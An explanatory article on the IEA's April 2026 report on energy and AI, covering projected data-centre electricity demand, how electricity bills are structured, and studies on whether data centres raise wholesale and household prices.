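# Electricity Prices, Energy Security and the Economy in the IEA's April 2026 Report on Energy and AI

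## The IEA report and how electricity is paid for

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris that collects energy statistics, publishes projections and advises governments on energy policy. On 16 April 2026 it published *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a study led by Thomas Spencer and Siddharth Singh of artificial intelligence's electricity use and its possible effects on energy prices, energy security and economic growth. Most of that electricity goes to data centres, the buildings full of servers where companies train and run AI models alongside ordinary cloud computing and storage. Many people who live near data centres suspect that they push up everyone else's electricity bills. The IEA concludes that data centres can raise these bills but do not have to.

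Governments created the IEA after the 1973 oil shock, as its executive director, Fatih Birol, recalled in the agency's *As risks multiply in a world thirsty for energy*. It first focused on oil and now also covers gas, coal, renewables, electricity markets and efficiency for 32 member countries and 14 association countries, including China, India and Indonesia. It cannot set tariffs or order power lines to be built. Its influence comes from its advice and from its data, which ministries and companies use in their own planning. It openly advocates policies for reliable, affordable and sustainable energy, so its reports contain recommendations as well as measurements.

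The April 2026 study follows *Energy and AI*, a survey of the whole subject that the IEA published in April 2025 (the 2025 report). The new study has eleven chapters, each on a single question. Three cover demand: whether recent market trends have changed the outlook, how far efficiency can slow the growth, and whether new sites are moving away from existing clusters. Five cover supply: the design of AI data centres, the contracts their operators sign, onsite gas plants, energy companies' share prices and, in chapter 8, the effect on electricity prices. The rest cover AI's effects on the energy sector and the economy, including energy security, robotics and the energy that an AI-driven boom in output would require. A reader can reasonably trust some chapters more than others, because the evidence varies. Some answers are supported by satellite images, while others rest on a survey of energy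 companies or an economic model.

Spencer and Singh list about thirty outside experts who commented on drafts. The reviewers include staff of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the chip designer NVIDIA, and of the equipment makers GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Schneider Electric. One came from PJM, which operates the grid and power markets in a region of the eastern United States that includes Virginia's data-centre cluster, and others came from several government bodies. The independent researchers include Jonathan Koomey, who has estimated the electricity use of computing for decades. The list has no consumer advocate or utility regulator, which is a regrettable gap for a study with a chapter on bills. Commenting on a draft does not imply endorsement, and the report represents the views of the IEA's staff, not necessarily those of member governments.

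### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, which puts 2024 at about 415 TWh. World electricity demand grew by 3% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the statement that accompanied the report. Electricity use grew by 50% at AI-focused data centres, which have many servers with specialised chips for training and running AI models.

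The central projection for data centre electricity use in 2030 is 950 TWh. The 2025 report projected 945 TWh, slightly more than Japan's total electricity consumption, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). AI-focused sites would triple their use to 465 TWh, according to the energy trade outlet Enlit World, citing the new study. The table gives these figures in TWh a year; those with "about" are calculated from the IEA's growth rates.

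| | 2024 | 2025 | 2030, projected in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres | about 100 | about 155 | 465 |
| Other data centres | about 310 | about 330 | about 485 |
| All data centres | about 415 | 485 | 950 |

Data centres' electricity use would have to grow by about 14% a year to rise from 485 to 950 TWh in five years, somewhat less than it grew in 2025. For use at AI-focused sites to triple over the same period, it would have to grow by about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. The central projection therefore includes a marked slowdown. Five more years of 50% growth would bring AI-focused sites alone to nearly 1,200 TWh. The IEA expects less mostly because of physical constraints. Gas turbines, transformers and grid connections are in short supply, as is the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The agency expects the memory shortage to last at least until the end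 of 2027. Money could become a constraint too, since data centres now cost more than technology companies can fund from their own balance sheets.

Data centres use a modest share of the world's electricity. They took about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh consumed in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. The agency expects global consumption to reach 33,600 TWh in 2030, as Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reported. Data centres' 950 TWh would be a little under 3% of that total, and they would account for about 9% of the growth between 2025 and 2030. These global percentages are a poor guide to anyone's bill, however, because prices form in regional markets and on local grids. Data centres cluster, so a country or state can have a large problem even when the world average barely changes.

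The IEA bases its projection on server shipments. Its modellers add the servers that manufacturers deliver to the existing stock, remove old machines as they wear out, and multiply the number of each type that remains by the electricity it uses. They then add the electricity used for cooling and other overheads. Counting delivered servers is more reliable than adding up the projects that developers have announced, because many of those will never open, and some could be counted more than once, since a developer can apply for grid connections in several places while intending to build in one.

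The method still depends on assumptions, above all about how heavily servers are used and how many manufacturers will ship several years from now. Even the 485 TWh figure for 2025 is an estimate, because nobody meters the world's data centres as a group. The IEA notes that growth in 2025 was in line with its projections. This gives some support to the shipment forecast but less to the assumed electricity use per server, because an error there could affect both the projection and the estimate. The IEA asks technology companies to disclose their consumption more systematically.

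Besides its central projection, the Base Case, the IEA presents three others. The Lift-Off Case assumes faster uptake of AI and fewer bottlenecks, the Headwinds Case assumes slower uptake and tighter bottlenecks, and the High Efficiency Case assumes faster gains in the computing work done per unit of electricity. The range reflects uncertainty about whether efficiency gains will outweigh the shift to more energy-intensive uses. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But video generation, step-by-step reasoning and agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task by itself, can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer. In April, Spencer and Singh judged the faster paths of demand growth to 2030 less likely than before because of the bottlenecks, but thought demand could be higher after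 that date. The IEA held the same view in June, in slides titled *Key questions on energy and AI* (IEA, 2026).

The IEA's latest projection for data centre electricity use in 2030 is slightly higher than April's. Its annual World Energy Outlook, published on 19 November 2026, put the figure at roughly 1,000 TWh, as Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reported. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, described this as double the present level. The figure comes from the Stated Policies Scenario, which counts policies that governments have firmly developed even if they are not yet in force, as Evans (2026) explained in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*. It is hard to tell whether this is a revision, because the new figure is a round number about 5% above April's, the scenario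 label is different, and Evans found the outlook's main scenarios little changed from the previous year. The 1,000 TWh figure is now the one to use for 2030, but the April analysis of prices, security and growth belongs with the earlier 950 TWh figure.

### Power, energy and the parts of a bill

Terawatt-hours measure energy, the amount of electricity a customer uses over a period. Power is the rate of use, measured in watts, and load is the power that a customer or a whole system draws at a given moment. A data centre with a constant load of 100 megawatts uses 100 × 8,760 hours = 876,000 megawatt-hours in a year, or just under 0.9 TWh. The Star compared a site of this size with 100,000 households, which implies an average load of one kilowatt per household. Using 950 TWh a year means an average load of about 108 gigawatts, equal to more than a thousand such sites running day and night.

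Power plants and grids must be large enough to meet peak demand, the highest load in a period, even if it lasts only a few hours on the hottest or coldest day of the year. Fuel costs depend on how much energy customers use, but much of the cost of plants and wires depends on peak demand, and their owners must recover it however much the equipment is used. Two customers with the same annual consumption can therefore cost quite different amounts to serve, depending on their load factor, which is average load divided by peak load.

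The wholesale price of electricity is what generators receive when they sell to suppliers and large buyers. The retail price is what households and firms pay. It adds several charges to the wholesale price, including grid charges and taxes, and different people decide each of them.

The first part of a bill pays for generation. Where a wholesale market exists, generators offer their output for each hour or shorter interval, and the market operator accepts offers from the cheapest upwards until supply meets demand. The last offer accepted normally sets the price for all accepted offers. Suppliers reduce their exposure to price swings by buying much of their electricity months or years ahead. In other places, including much of the American South-East, one utility owns the power plants and the grid, and a state commission decides which costs it may recover from customers and what return it may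 earn on its investment.

Capacity payments go to power plants and other resources for being available at times of peak demand, and are separate from any payment for the electricity they deliver. PJM sets these payments through an auction, called a capacity market, and suppliers pass the cost on to customers. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, has no capacity market, so generators there must recover their investment mainly from high energy prices when supply is short. A utility that owns its plants usually includes the cost of capacity in its general rates, so customers don't see it as a separate item.

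Grid charges pay for the high-voltage transmission lines that carry electricity over long distances and the distribution networks that deliver it to customers. Building competing networks would be wasteful, so one company runs each network and regulators control what it may charge. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves most transmission rates, while state commissions approve distribution charges for investor-owned utilities. In Europe, national regulators oversee most network charges. The regulator also approves how the network company divides its costs among households, shops and industry. When a utility builds a substation for a data centre, this division determines how much of the cost other customers pay.

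The rest is the supplier's costs and margin, plus taxes and levies that governments set, often to fund renewable energy or help poorer customers.

In a hypothetical $100 household bill, $40 goes to generation, $10 to capacity, $35 to the grid, and $15 to taxes and the supplier's costs. A 25% rise in the cost of generation adds $10 to the bill. If the capacity price triples, the bill rises by $20, although capacity was the smallest item. If generation becomes 10% cheaper at wholesale while grid charges rise by 20%, the household pays $3 more. Studies of wholesale prices and studies of retail bills can therefore have opposite findings about the same region and both be correct. Wholesale prices and bills may also change at different times, because suppliers buy ahead and regulators revise grid charges only periodically. A new data centre may affect the wholesale price well before it affects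 a bill, or the reverse.

Other factors also affect these bills. In 2026 the war in the Middle East disrupted shipments of liquefied natural gas through the Strait of Hormuz and raised the cost of generating electricity in many regions, as the IEA noted in its mid-year update. A household near a new data centre whose bill rose that year cannot tell from the total what caused the increase.

### The IEA's conclusions

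The IEA estimates that extra economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1% to 4% above what it would otherwise be, much less than the effect of energy policy and technology. It also finds that AI and energy supply have become more dependent on each other, citing strained supply chains for turbines and critical minerals, attacks on data centres in conflict zones, and AI tools that can help protect or attack a grid. On prices, it concludes that new demand can raise them where supply is tight and lower them where there is spare capacity. Data centres need not make electricity more expensive, according to the IEA, if governments and grid operators plan ahead, reward flexible use and allocate costs fairly. These measures are also at the core of the three policy principles it proposes.

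The conclusion on prices is the hardest to test because it depends on conditions such as good planning. A rise in a region's bills after data centres arrive does not refute it, since planning there may have been poor, and a fall may only reflect cheaper fuel. Any test has to start with these conditions and with why the same new load should make electricity cheaper on one grid and more expensive on another.

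## Why new demand can lower or raise the price per unit

The IEA estimates that recovering the capital invested in plants and networks makes up around 40–60% of the total cost of an electricity system. This cost hardly changes when the equipment stands idle, so the price of each megawatt-hour (MWh) depends heavily on how fully customers use the equipment. A data centre that can run on existing plants and lines spreads the same fixed cost over more units. One that needs new plants and lines also adds to the fixed cost, so the price per unit can rise or fall.

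The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit organisation funded largely by electricity companies, says in *Win-Win Watts* (2026) that new demand lowers the average price if serving it costs less per unit than the system's average, counting all the new plants and lines it requires. If serving it costs more, the price rises. This rule is little more than arithmetic, but it is hard to estimate what a particular data centre costs to serve, and that cost changes over time.

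### The short run and the long run

When a data centre opens, the grid operator has to supply it from existing plants and lines. On a grid with spare capacity, this costs little more than the fuel. On a tight grid, the operator must run plants that would otherwise be idle, usually because they are inefficient or burn expensive fuel, and this raises the wholesale price. Clusters of data centres can also fill the lines into their area, which is called congestion. The operator then has to run an expensive plant nearby even if a cheaper one is idle elsewhere. The IEA adds that operators may have to buy emergency reserves at short notice if a cluster grows very fast.

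Given a few more years, companies can build lines that relieve congestion and plants that displace the most expensive old ones, but customers then have to pay for the new lines and plants. EPRI notes that new plants are sometimes cheaper than the existing fleet, in which case growth can lower the average price even without spare capacity. But new plants often cost more than old ones whose owners have already recovered most of their investment.

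Utilities would replace many ageing plants even without new data centres. EPRI therefore argues that the comparison should be with the system's future average cost, not today's. A data centre can help pay for replacements that other customers would otherwise have funded alone. The argument is fair, but the benefit is hard to verify because nobody can observe what the utility would have built without the data centre.

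How long a grid stays short of spare capacity depends partly on how much notice its planners get. The IEA says companies can deploy a data centre in one to two years, while major power lines and plants typically take much longer. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026), a forecast by the consultancy DNV and staff of ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, gives a longer timeline for data centres. Texas developers reported 1.5 to 2.5 years for construction, but four to six years for planning and permitting. Planners could therefore have several years' notice if they could tell which proposals will go ahead.

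### A worked example

A hypothetical utility's customers have a peak demand of 10 gigawatts (GW) and an average load of 6 GW, a load factor of 60%. They buy 52.6 TWh a year. The utility's fixed costs are $2.6 billion a year, or $49.5/MWh. Its variable costs, mostly fuel, are $50/MWh, so the average price is $99.5/MWh and fixed costs make up about half of it.

A data centre with a peak load of 1 GW and a load factor of 85% then connects to the grid. It uses 1 GW × 0.85 × 8,760 hours = 7,446 GWh, or 7.45 TWh, a year, which raises total sales to 60.0 TWh. The table shows the resulting fixed cost per unit, depending on how much the utility has to spend on new plants and lines.

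| | New fixed costs a year | Electricity sold | Fixed cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | none | 52.6 TWh | $49.5 |
| Spare capacity | none | 60.0 TWh | $43.3 |
| Break-even | $368 million | 60.0 TWh | $49.5 |
| Expensive new plants and lines | $600 million | 60.0 TWh | $53.3 |
| Break-even spending, half the expected use | $368 million | 56.3 TWh | $52.7 |

The break-even figure is the new fixed cost that leaves the fixed cost per unit unchanged, so that (F + C) / (E + e) = F / E, where F is existing fixed costs, C is new fixed costs, E is existing sales and e is the data centre's consumption. This simplifies to C = e × F / E, which here is 7.45 TWh × $49.5/MWh, or about $368 million a year. The fixed cost per unit therefore rises only if the data centre adds more fixed cost per unit it consumes than other customers already pay.

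A system with low fixed costs therefore has a low break-even point. If existing customers paid only $30/MWh towards fixed costs, the same data centre would raise the price once it needed more than about $223 million a year in new equipment. For this reason, EPRI expects growth to lower prices more often on expensive systems than on cheap ones. But large electricity users tend to look for places with cheap power, where their arrival is more likely to raise the price.

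The saving from using spare capacity is also easy to exaggerate. *The Economics of High Load Factor Customers*, an unsigned paper, adds a 1 GW data centre to a system that sells 10 TWh a year and calculates that the fixed cost per unit falls by 44%. This assumes that the utility needs no new equipment. But at a load factor of 55%, which the paper gives as the US average, a system of that size would have a peak of only about 2.1 GW. It would need spare capacity equal to nearly half its peak, far more than utilities normally keep. The paper's author concedes that the assumption often fails.

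Spare capacity is also becoming scarcer. In a 2024 assessment cited by EPRI, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, projected that roughly half of the jurisdictions it covers could have too little reserve capacity by 2029.

### Load factor and capacity utilisation

In the last row of the table, the utility builds for a 1 GW data centre, but the site's load peaks at 500 megawatts (MW) and averages 425 MW. Its load factor is still 85%, but its capacity utilisation is only 42.5%. Capacity utilisation is average load divided by the maximum load the site or its grid connection was designed for, here 1,000 MW.

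A high load factor helps lower the price because the site buys a lot of electricity for each megawatt of its peak. If the data centre in the example uses all of its 1 GW, the system's average load is 6.85 GW and its peak is at most 11 GW, so its load factor rises from 60% to at least 62%. Low capacity utilisation raises the price if the utility has built equipment that the site doesn't use. If the data centre is half empty, average load is 6.4 GW on a system that can serve 11 GW, or 58%. The plants and lines are then used less fully than before the data centre connected, even though its own load is very steady.

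The IEA puts data centres' load factors at about 75–90%, drawing on data from large sites in the United Kingdom. EPRI gives 70–90%, compared with about 55% for the US electricity system as a whole. Load factors may be lower in Texas. *Powering the Future of AI* (2026) reports load factors consistently above 67% for British data centres, but only above 52% for a group of Texas hyperscale sites (very large data centres that serve companies such as Google and Amazon). The Texas sites' loads also varied more by day and by season. The 67% and 52% figures are minimums, so the averages could be well within the IEA's range, but a site near the Texas minimum would be no steadier than the US system as a whole.

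Even a steady load can be expensive to serve, because a data centre that runs day and night also runs on the hottest afternoon of the year, when the grid is under most strain. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that data centres in Texas drew about 2.8 GW at times of summer peak demand in 2025. Their estimate of annual consumption, 25.2 TWh, implies an average load of 2.9 GW, so data centres as a group used about as much power at the peak as they did on average.

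Evidence on capacity utilisation suggests that a grid planned around developers' requests could be underused. Rosenberg and colleagues studied metered loads at 54 Texas sites, including 34 hyperscale data centres and 13 cryptocurrency mines. Among sites with at least four and a half years of operation, the highest load levelled off at 40–50% of the authorised grid connection after two years. The average daily peak was about 20% of the connection for almost three years and rose to 30% by the end of the record. Average load must have been lower, since these figures are peaks.

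The Texas results have two limitations. Sites with such long records predate most of the AI boom, and only six of the 54 were hyperscale AI sites. Cryptocurrency miners can also switch off more freely than most users when electricity is expensive, which lowers their average use.

Utilisation appears higher nationally, though still well short of full use. *Powering Intelligence*, an EPRI study by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, estimates that US data centres used 177–192 TWh in 2024 and had 35–44 GW of nominal capacity for computing equipment. Dividing the average load by that capacity gives a utilisation of 46–63%. The computing equipment's true utilisation is lower, because the electricity total includes cooling and other overheads while the capacity figure does not.

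The gap has several causes. Operators install servers in stages, so a new building starts nearly empty. The IEA adds that developers reserve more grid capacity than they need at first, because they are unsure of future demand and fear that a rival will take what is left. Some sites also take a long time to start operating. In the Texas sample, the median hyperscale cloud site began operating 88 days after it first drew power, but a tenth took more than 1,000 days. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) warns against treating developers' announced capacity as a forecast of peak demand.

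Even a full data center draws less than its rated power. According to *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), engineers size the electrical equipment for the worst cooling conditions and add a margin for contingencies and expansion. The study assumes an average draw of 70% of rated capacity in its high scenario for AI. Servers also rarely all reach their maximum draw at once. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) simulated a co-location site, where several companies rent space from one operator, and found that load peaked at about 73% of the rated 10 MW even with every server in use.

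Low utilisation need not be expensive if planners expect it. A utility that expects a 1 GW request to become a 500 MW load can build for 500 MW and expand later. It then risks having too little capacity if the data centre uses the full 1 GW, and developers have little reason to reveal how much they expect to use.

### When variable costs rise

The example keeps variable costs at $50/MWh, although the extra electricity may come from more expensive plants. With spare capacity, the data centre cuts the fixed cost per unit by about $6. A 12% rise in the average variable cost would cancel this saving.

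Whether customers face such a rise depends on how their region sets prices. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026) contrasts utilities that recover their actual costs with wholesale markets that pay every generator the bid of the last plant needed. Suppose the data centre's 7.45 TWh comes from plants that cost $80/MWh to run. If a utility averages its costs, its variable costs would rise by $3.7/MWh across all sales, and customers would still be better off. In a wholesale market, a $10/MWh rise in the last plant's bid would add about $600 million a year to the cost of 60 TWh, even if most generators' own costs had not changed.

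In such a market, the extra income from fuller use of power plants goes to their owners. Only regulated charges, chiefly those for the grid, fall automatically as sales grow. High prices should eventually attract new plants, which would bring prices down again, but customers pay the high prices in the meantime.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, modelled this short-run effect in *Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand* (2026). It started with its forecast for 2026 and 2027 and raised demand growth by half in regions with many new data centres. It added no power plants, because companies could hardly build more by 2027. In ERCOT, the modelled average wholesale price in 2027 is $37/MWh (79%) higher than in the original forecast. In PJM, it is only $2.60/MWh (4%) higher.

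The Texas grid (ERCOT) has few connections to its neighbours, and in late summer high demand coincides with weak wind, so the operator needs its most expensive plants. PJM can import electricity and has more coal and gas capacity. The extra demand is also much larger in Texas. Based on the EIA's growth rates, demand in 2027 would be about 9% above the original forecast in ERCOT and 3% above it in PJM.

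Even the small increase in PJM is large compared with the benefit of spreading fixed costs, which in the worked example is only about $1.4/MWh for 3% more sales. The EIA also assumes that the extra demand raises the price of gas by about $0.50 per million British thermal units (Btu). A modern gas plant burns roughly seven million Btu to produce one MWh, so its fuel would cost about $3.50/MWh more. Higher gas prices could therefore explain most of the modelled increase outside Texas, even if the grid made little extra use of less efficient plants.

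### When customers pay different prices

The example also spreads fixed costs evenly over every unit sold, whereas utilities charge households and large users different rates. If the data centre connects to a system with spare capacity but negotiates a discount and pays only $10/MWh towards fixed costs, the amount other customers pay towards them falls from $49.5/MWh to about $48, not to $43.3. If instead the data centre needs $600 million of new equipment a year and pays for all of it, the average fixed cost rises to $53.3/MWh while everyone else still pays $49.5. The average price can therefore rise while household bills stay the same, provided the contract assigns the new costs to the data centre.

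Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), of the consultancy E3, use a real tariff instead of the average price in *Beyond the Headlines*. CloudHQ, a data centre developer, paid for the study and reviewed it before publication. The study compares what a hypothetical 100 MW data centre in Virginia would pay the utility Dominion with what it would cost to serve, assuming no spare generation or transmission capacity. Over the life of the equipment, in present-value terms, the data centre would pay $836 million and cost $799 million to serve, a net benefit of $37 million. For a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, the estimated benefit per unit comes to about 30 cents a year.

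With other assumptions about the mix and cost of generation, the result ranges from a net benefit of $166 million to a net cost of $92 million. A 5% cost overrun would eliminate the benefit in the central case, which also assumes that Dominion buys 60% of the data centre's electricity from PJM's market. One 100 MW site would barely affect the market price, but dozens could raise it for every buyer, so the benefit of a cluster may be much smaller than the sum of the benefits estimated for each site alone, or negative.

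## Comparisons of prices across states and countries

Up to 2024, electricity prices did not rise most where demand grew most, either across a group of rich countries or across American states. This suggests that growing demand does not generally make electricity more expensive, but it is weaker evidence about data centres than it may seem. Studies that look at data centres separately disagree on whether they have raised or lowered household prices.

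### The IEA's two comparisons

The IEA first compares household electricity prices with general inflation. From January 2019 to December 2025, household electricity prices rose faster than overall consumer prices in the European Union, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. This helps explain why bills have become a political issue, but it is weak evidence about the effect of data centres, because the 2022 energy crisis raised prices in many places whether or not they had data centres.

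In a second comparison, the IEA plots the change in inflation-adjusted retail prices between 2019 and 2024 against the change in electricity demand for US states, EU countries, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. It finds only a weak relationship. In the EU, prices often rose while demand was flat or falling. US states with faster demand growth generally did not have larger price increases.

The IEA warns that this comparison does not control for anything else that affects prices, such as fuel costs, taxes, subsidies and network charges. Two countries with the same growth in demand could have very different prices because one government subsidised bills during the crisis. State and national averages can also hide price increases around a cluster of data centres.

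Prices can also affect demand, and the IEA suggests that high prices may have reduced demand in Europe. If so, some prices would rise while demand fell even if extra demand does push prices up, and the two effects could partly cancel out in the chart. The comparison is good evidence against little more than the claim that prices always follow demand.

### Load growth in 48 American states

The IEA's reading of the American data agrees with an earlier study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025) found that the average retail price in the 48 contiguous states rose by 23% between 2019 and 2024, roughly in line with inflation. The IEA's American figure is higher relative to inflation partly because it covers only households, whose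 prices rose faster than those of businesses. It also includes 2025, when US prices outpaced inflation, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues.

Wiser and colleagues used a regression to estimate how the price change varied with each factor while holding the others constant. They included load growth, rooftop solar, large wind and solar plants, state renewable energy mandates, exposure to gas prices, major power cuts, the earlier price trend and a separate term for California. California's prices rose by 6.2 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) after inflation, more than twice the increase in any other state, largely because of wildfire costs.

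In the main estimate, 10% more load was associated with a price 0.6 cents/kWh ($6/MWh) lower, with a standard error of 0.1 cents. Load growth had a negative coefficient in all five overlapping five-year periods tested, but it was statistically significant in only three. For 2019–2024, the model's predictions were within half a cent of the actual price change in 38 states. That fit is close, but a model with eight variables can fit 48 observations well even if some of them don't affect prices.

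The load effect is also surprisingly large. For the hypothetical utility in the earlier example, selling 10% more electricity without any new equipment would lower the price by only $4.5/MWh. Real utilities may have higher fixed costs, but the mix of customers could also explain part of the difference.

Suppose a state sells 20 TWh to households at 16 cents/kWh and 30 TWh to businesses at 10 cents, an average of 12.4 cents. Data centres then add 5 TWh at 8 cents. This 10% increase in load lowers the average price by 0.4 cents to 12.0 cents, although no existing customer pays less. The fall is two-thirds of the effect that Wiser and colleagues estimated. The IEA's second comparison has the same problem because it averages household and industrial prices.

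When Wiser and colleagues looked at household prices alone, the effect of load growth was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They note that commercial customers led the growth in load and that utilities have tended to allocate costs in ways that favour large customers. A fall in the average price is therefore poor evidence that households paid less.

Cheap electricity may also attract new load. Wiser and colleagues argue that reverse causation is limited because customers change their consumption little when prices change. Estimates suggest that a 10% price increase reduces consumption by only about 1% in the short run. This reasonably answers the concern that high prices suppress demand, but it doesn't address how prices affect where companies build. If a developer expects wildfire costs to raise prices in California and builds in another state, load will grow faster where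 prices rise more slowly, even if the data centre has no effect on either state's prices.

### Separating data centres from other demand

Load growth also comes from new factories, shops and air conditioners. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) separates data centres from these other sources by using commercial records of the computing capacity that opened in each state from 2015 to 2024. Watten and Blanford work at the industry-funded EPRI. The study measures what households pay for a given amount of electricity, so lower prices for data centres cannot distort the result.

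Watten and colleagues found almost no effect when they followed the same states over time. Household prices were about 0.2% lower for each doubling of the added capacity. But this comparison could be biased in either direction. If developers avoid states where prices are rising, it makes data centres look better for bills than they are. It makes them look worse if developers who want a fast connection prefer utilities that spend heavily on their grids.

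To get around this, Watten and colleagues looked for something that influences where data centres go but has no other effect on electricity prices, and chose the length of interstate highway that the federal government planned for each state in 1947. Fibre-optic cables often run along these highways, and data centres need fibre. The researchers first predicted each state's data centre capacity from its planned highways and factors such as population and economic output, then tested whether states with more predicted capacity have lower household prices. Economists call this an instrumental-variables estimate, and the highway plan is the instrument.

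Watten and colleagues estimate a coefficient of −0.035 on a logarithmic scale, which means that doubling data centre capacity lowers household prices by about 2.4%, not the 3.5% they report. The 95% confidence interval, converted the same way, runs from about 1% to 8%. For 2019–2024 alone, the estimated effect is half as large.

The highway plan is a fairly weak predictor of capacity over the full ten years, although the confidence interval allows for this. A bigger concern is that the plan never changes, so the method can only compare different states, not the same state over time. Watten and colleagues compare states within 16 regions. Texas, California, Florida and New York are each their own region, so the method has no other states to compare them with, even though Texas is a major data centre market. States with more planned highway also tend to be larger, and size could affect the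 cost of electricity in ways that population and economic output don't capture. The study provides stronger evidence against a general increase in household prices than for the decrease it estimates.

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, also used fibre to predict where data centres would go, but found that data centres raised prices. They compared changes in US counties from 1995 to 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2020. Their prediction combined each county's closeness to long-distance fibre and its share of the country's urban college population in 1980 with the growth of data centre revenue abroad, which should have little to do with conditions in any one US county.

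In the main estimates, counties with more predicted data centre growth had larger electricity price increases in all four periods. The coefficient for 1995–2020 is 0.009. The figures make more sense as dollars per kWh, which would mean an increase of about 0.9 cents per kWh for each 2.7-fold increase in data centre revenue. The paper instead treats the coefficient as an approximate percentage change, or 0.9%, but on that scale the average county's price would have risen by only 3.8% in 25 years, which is implausibly little.

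These estimates compare counties across the whole country without controlling for other causes of price changes. Counties with many graduates in 1980 are often in big coastal cities, where prices may have risen for unrelated reasons. When Alvarez and colleagues compared counties only with others in the same state, the coefficient fell to 0.001 and was no longer statistically significant. The original result may therefore reflect differences between states. But one utility often charges the same rates across many counties, so comparing counties within a state could miss a real effect.

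In a revised version, Alvarez and colleagues replaced their instrument with one based on the points where data centres can connect to long-distance fibre and on terrain, which affects the cost of laying that fibre. They still found that data centres raised electricity prices, but only at longer horizons.

### Prices near new data centres

Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng found a larger local effect. They compared counties before and after a data centre opened, and estimated that electricity prices rose by about 5% in those where they could measure the effect cleanly, which were only some of the counties in the study, according to Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*. The estimate also relies on an assumption about how prices would have changed if the data centre had gone elsewhere. Alvarez and colleagues object that developers choose counties for their expected growth, energy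 supply and other advantages, any of which could also affect later prices.

Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California traced prices from individual points on the grid to household bills. Hiatt and Mark Mills summarised the results in *Rising Electricity Rates*, a brief from the National Center for Energy Analytics (NCEA), a think tank that blames wind and solar power for rising rates. (Wiser and colleagues linked state renewable mandates to higher prices, but found no discernible increase from the three-quarters of new wind and solar built without mandates.) The table gives the main findings.

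| Price | Where and when | Change associated with data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion charge at a point on the grid | California, 2020–25 | $1.45–2.30/MWh higher after a data centre opens |
| Wholesale price in a zone | 55 zones in four markets, including PJM and ERCOT, 2020–25 | $3.44/MWh higher in the following year |
| Household price | US utilities, 2015–25 | 0.62% higher when a utility's data centre capacity doubles |

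The California result is the easiest to interpret. The grid operator sets one energy price for the whole system and adds a local charge where lines are congested. Ryu and Hiatt found that this charge rose near new data centres relative to similar places without them, while the energy price did not differ. Most households would barely notice the increase, because their utility averages its costs over a large territory.

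The zone estimate is less convincing. Ryu and Hiatt attribute the increase to the energy component of the price. But grid operators such as PJM set this component for their whole market, so it cannot rise in one zone relative to another in the same market at the same time. The result must come from differences between markets or periods, which other causes could more easily explain. Ryu and Hiatt adjusted for gas prices, one of the most important of these causes.

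Doubling a utility's data centre capacity was associated with a household price increase of $1.00–1.06/MWh, or less than $1 a month on a typical bill. The increase was mainly among customers of co-operatives and municipal utilities, which the brief suggests are less able to protect themselves against wholesale price swings. There was no statistically significant effect for investor-owned utilities, which serve 68% of retail customers in the study's sample. Ryu and Hiatt treat the household result only as an association, because fast-growing areas may attract data centres and also have rising rates for unrelated reasons, which would make data centres' effect on prices look larger than it is.

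The household estimates for a doubling of capacity therefore range from an increase of about 0.6% to a decrease of about 2.4%, a difference of about $3 on a $100 bill. The studies measure capacity differently, so they are not strictly comparable, but neither is evidence that data centres caused much of the recent rise in the average household's bill. Yue and Zeng's 5% increase would be a larger burden, but only in the counties it applies to.

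Wholesale prices show an increase more clearly. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) estimated in *Processing Power* that existing data centres had raised US wholesale prices by 2–6% on average (3–5% in an earlier version), and by much more in regions with major clusters. They modelled which power plants would run each hour to meet demand at the lowest cost, rather than comparing places. This avoids the problem of where developers choose to build, but it remains uncertain which plants would exist without data centres. If generation makes up $40 of a $100 bill, a 2–6% increase in its cost adds between 80 cents and $2.40, before any saving from spreading grid costs over more sales.

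### Growth since 2024

Most of these studies end before the largest increase in AI demand. The IEA's comparison of prices and demand, the Berkeley Lab regression and the EPRI study all stop in 2024, and the first version of the county study by Alvarez and colleagues stops in 2020. Data centres used about 4.5% of US electricity in 2024, and EPRI projects 9–17% by 2030. In most states, they were still too small a part of total load for a statewide average to be a good measure of their effect. In Virginia, however, data centres used more than 20% of the electricity, and the price increase was still close to the national average.

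The grid also had more room for new demand in those years. Ryu and Hiatt's data run through 2025, but they note that reserves of generating capacity were still mostly adequate and that price effects could grow as reserves shrink. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse the decrease they found. They also exclude any effect of data centres on the national gas price, but expect that this effect was small up to 2024.

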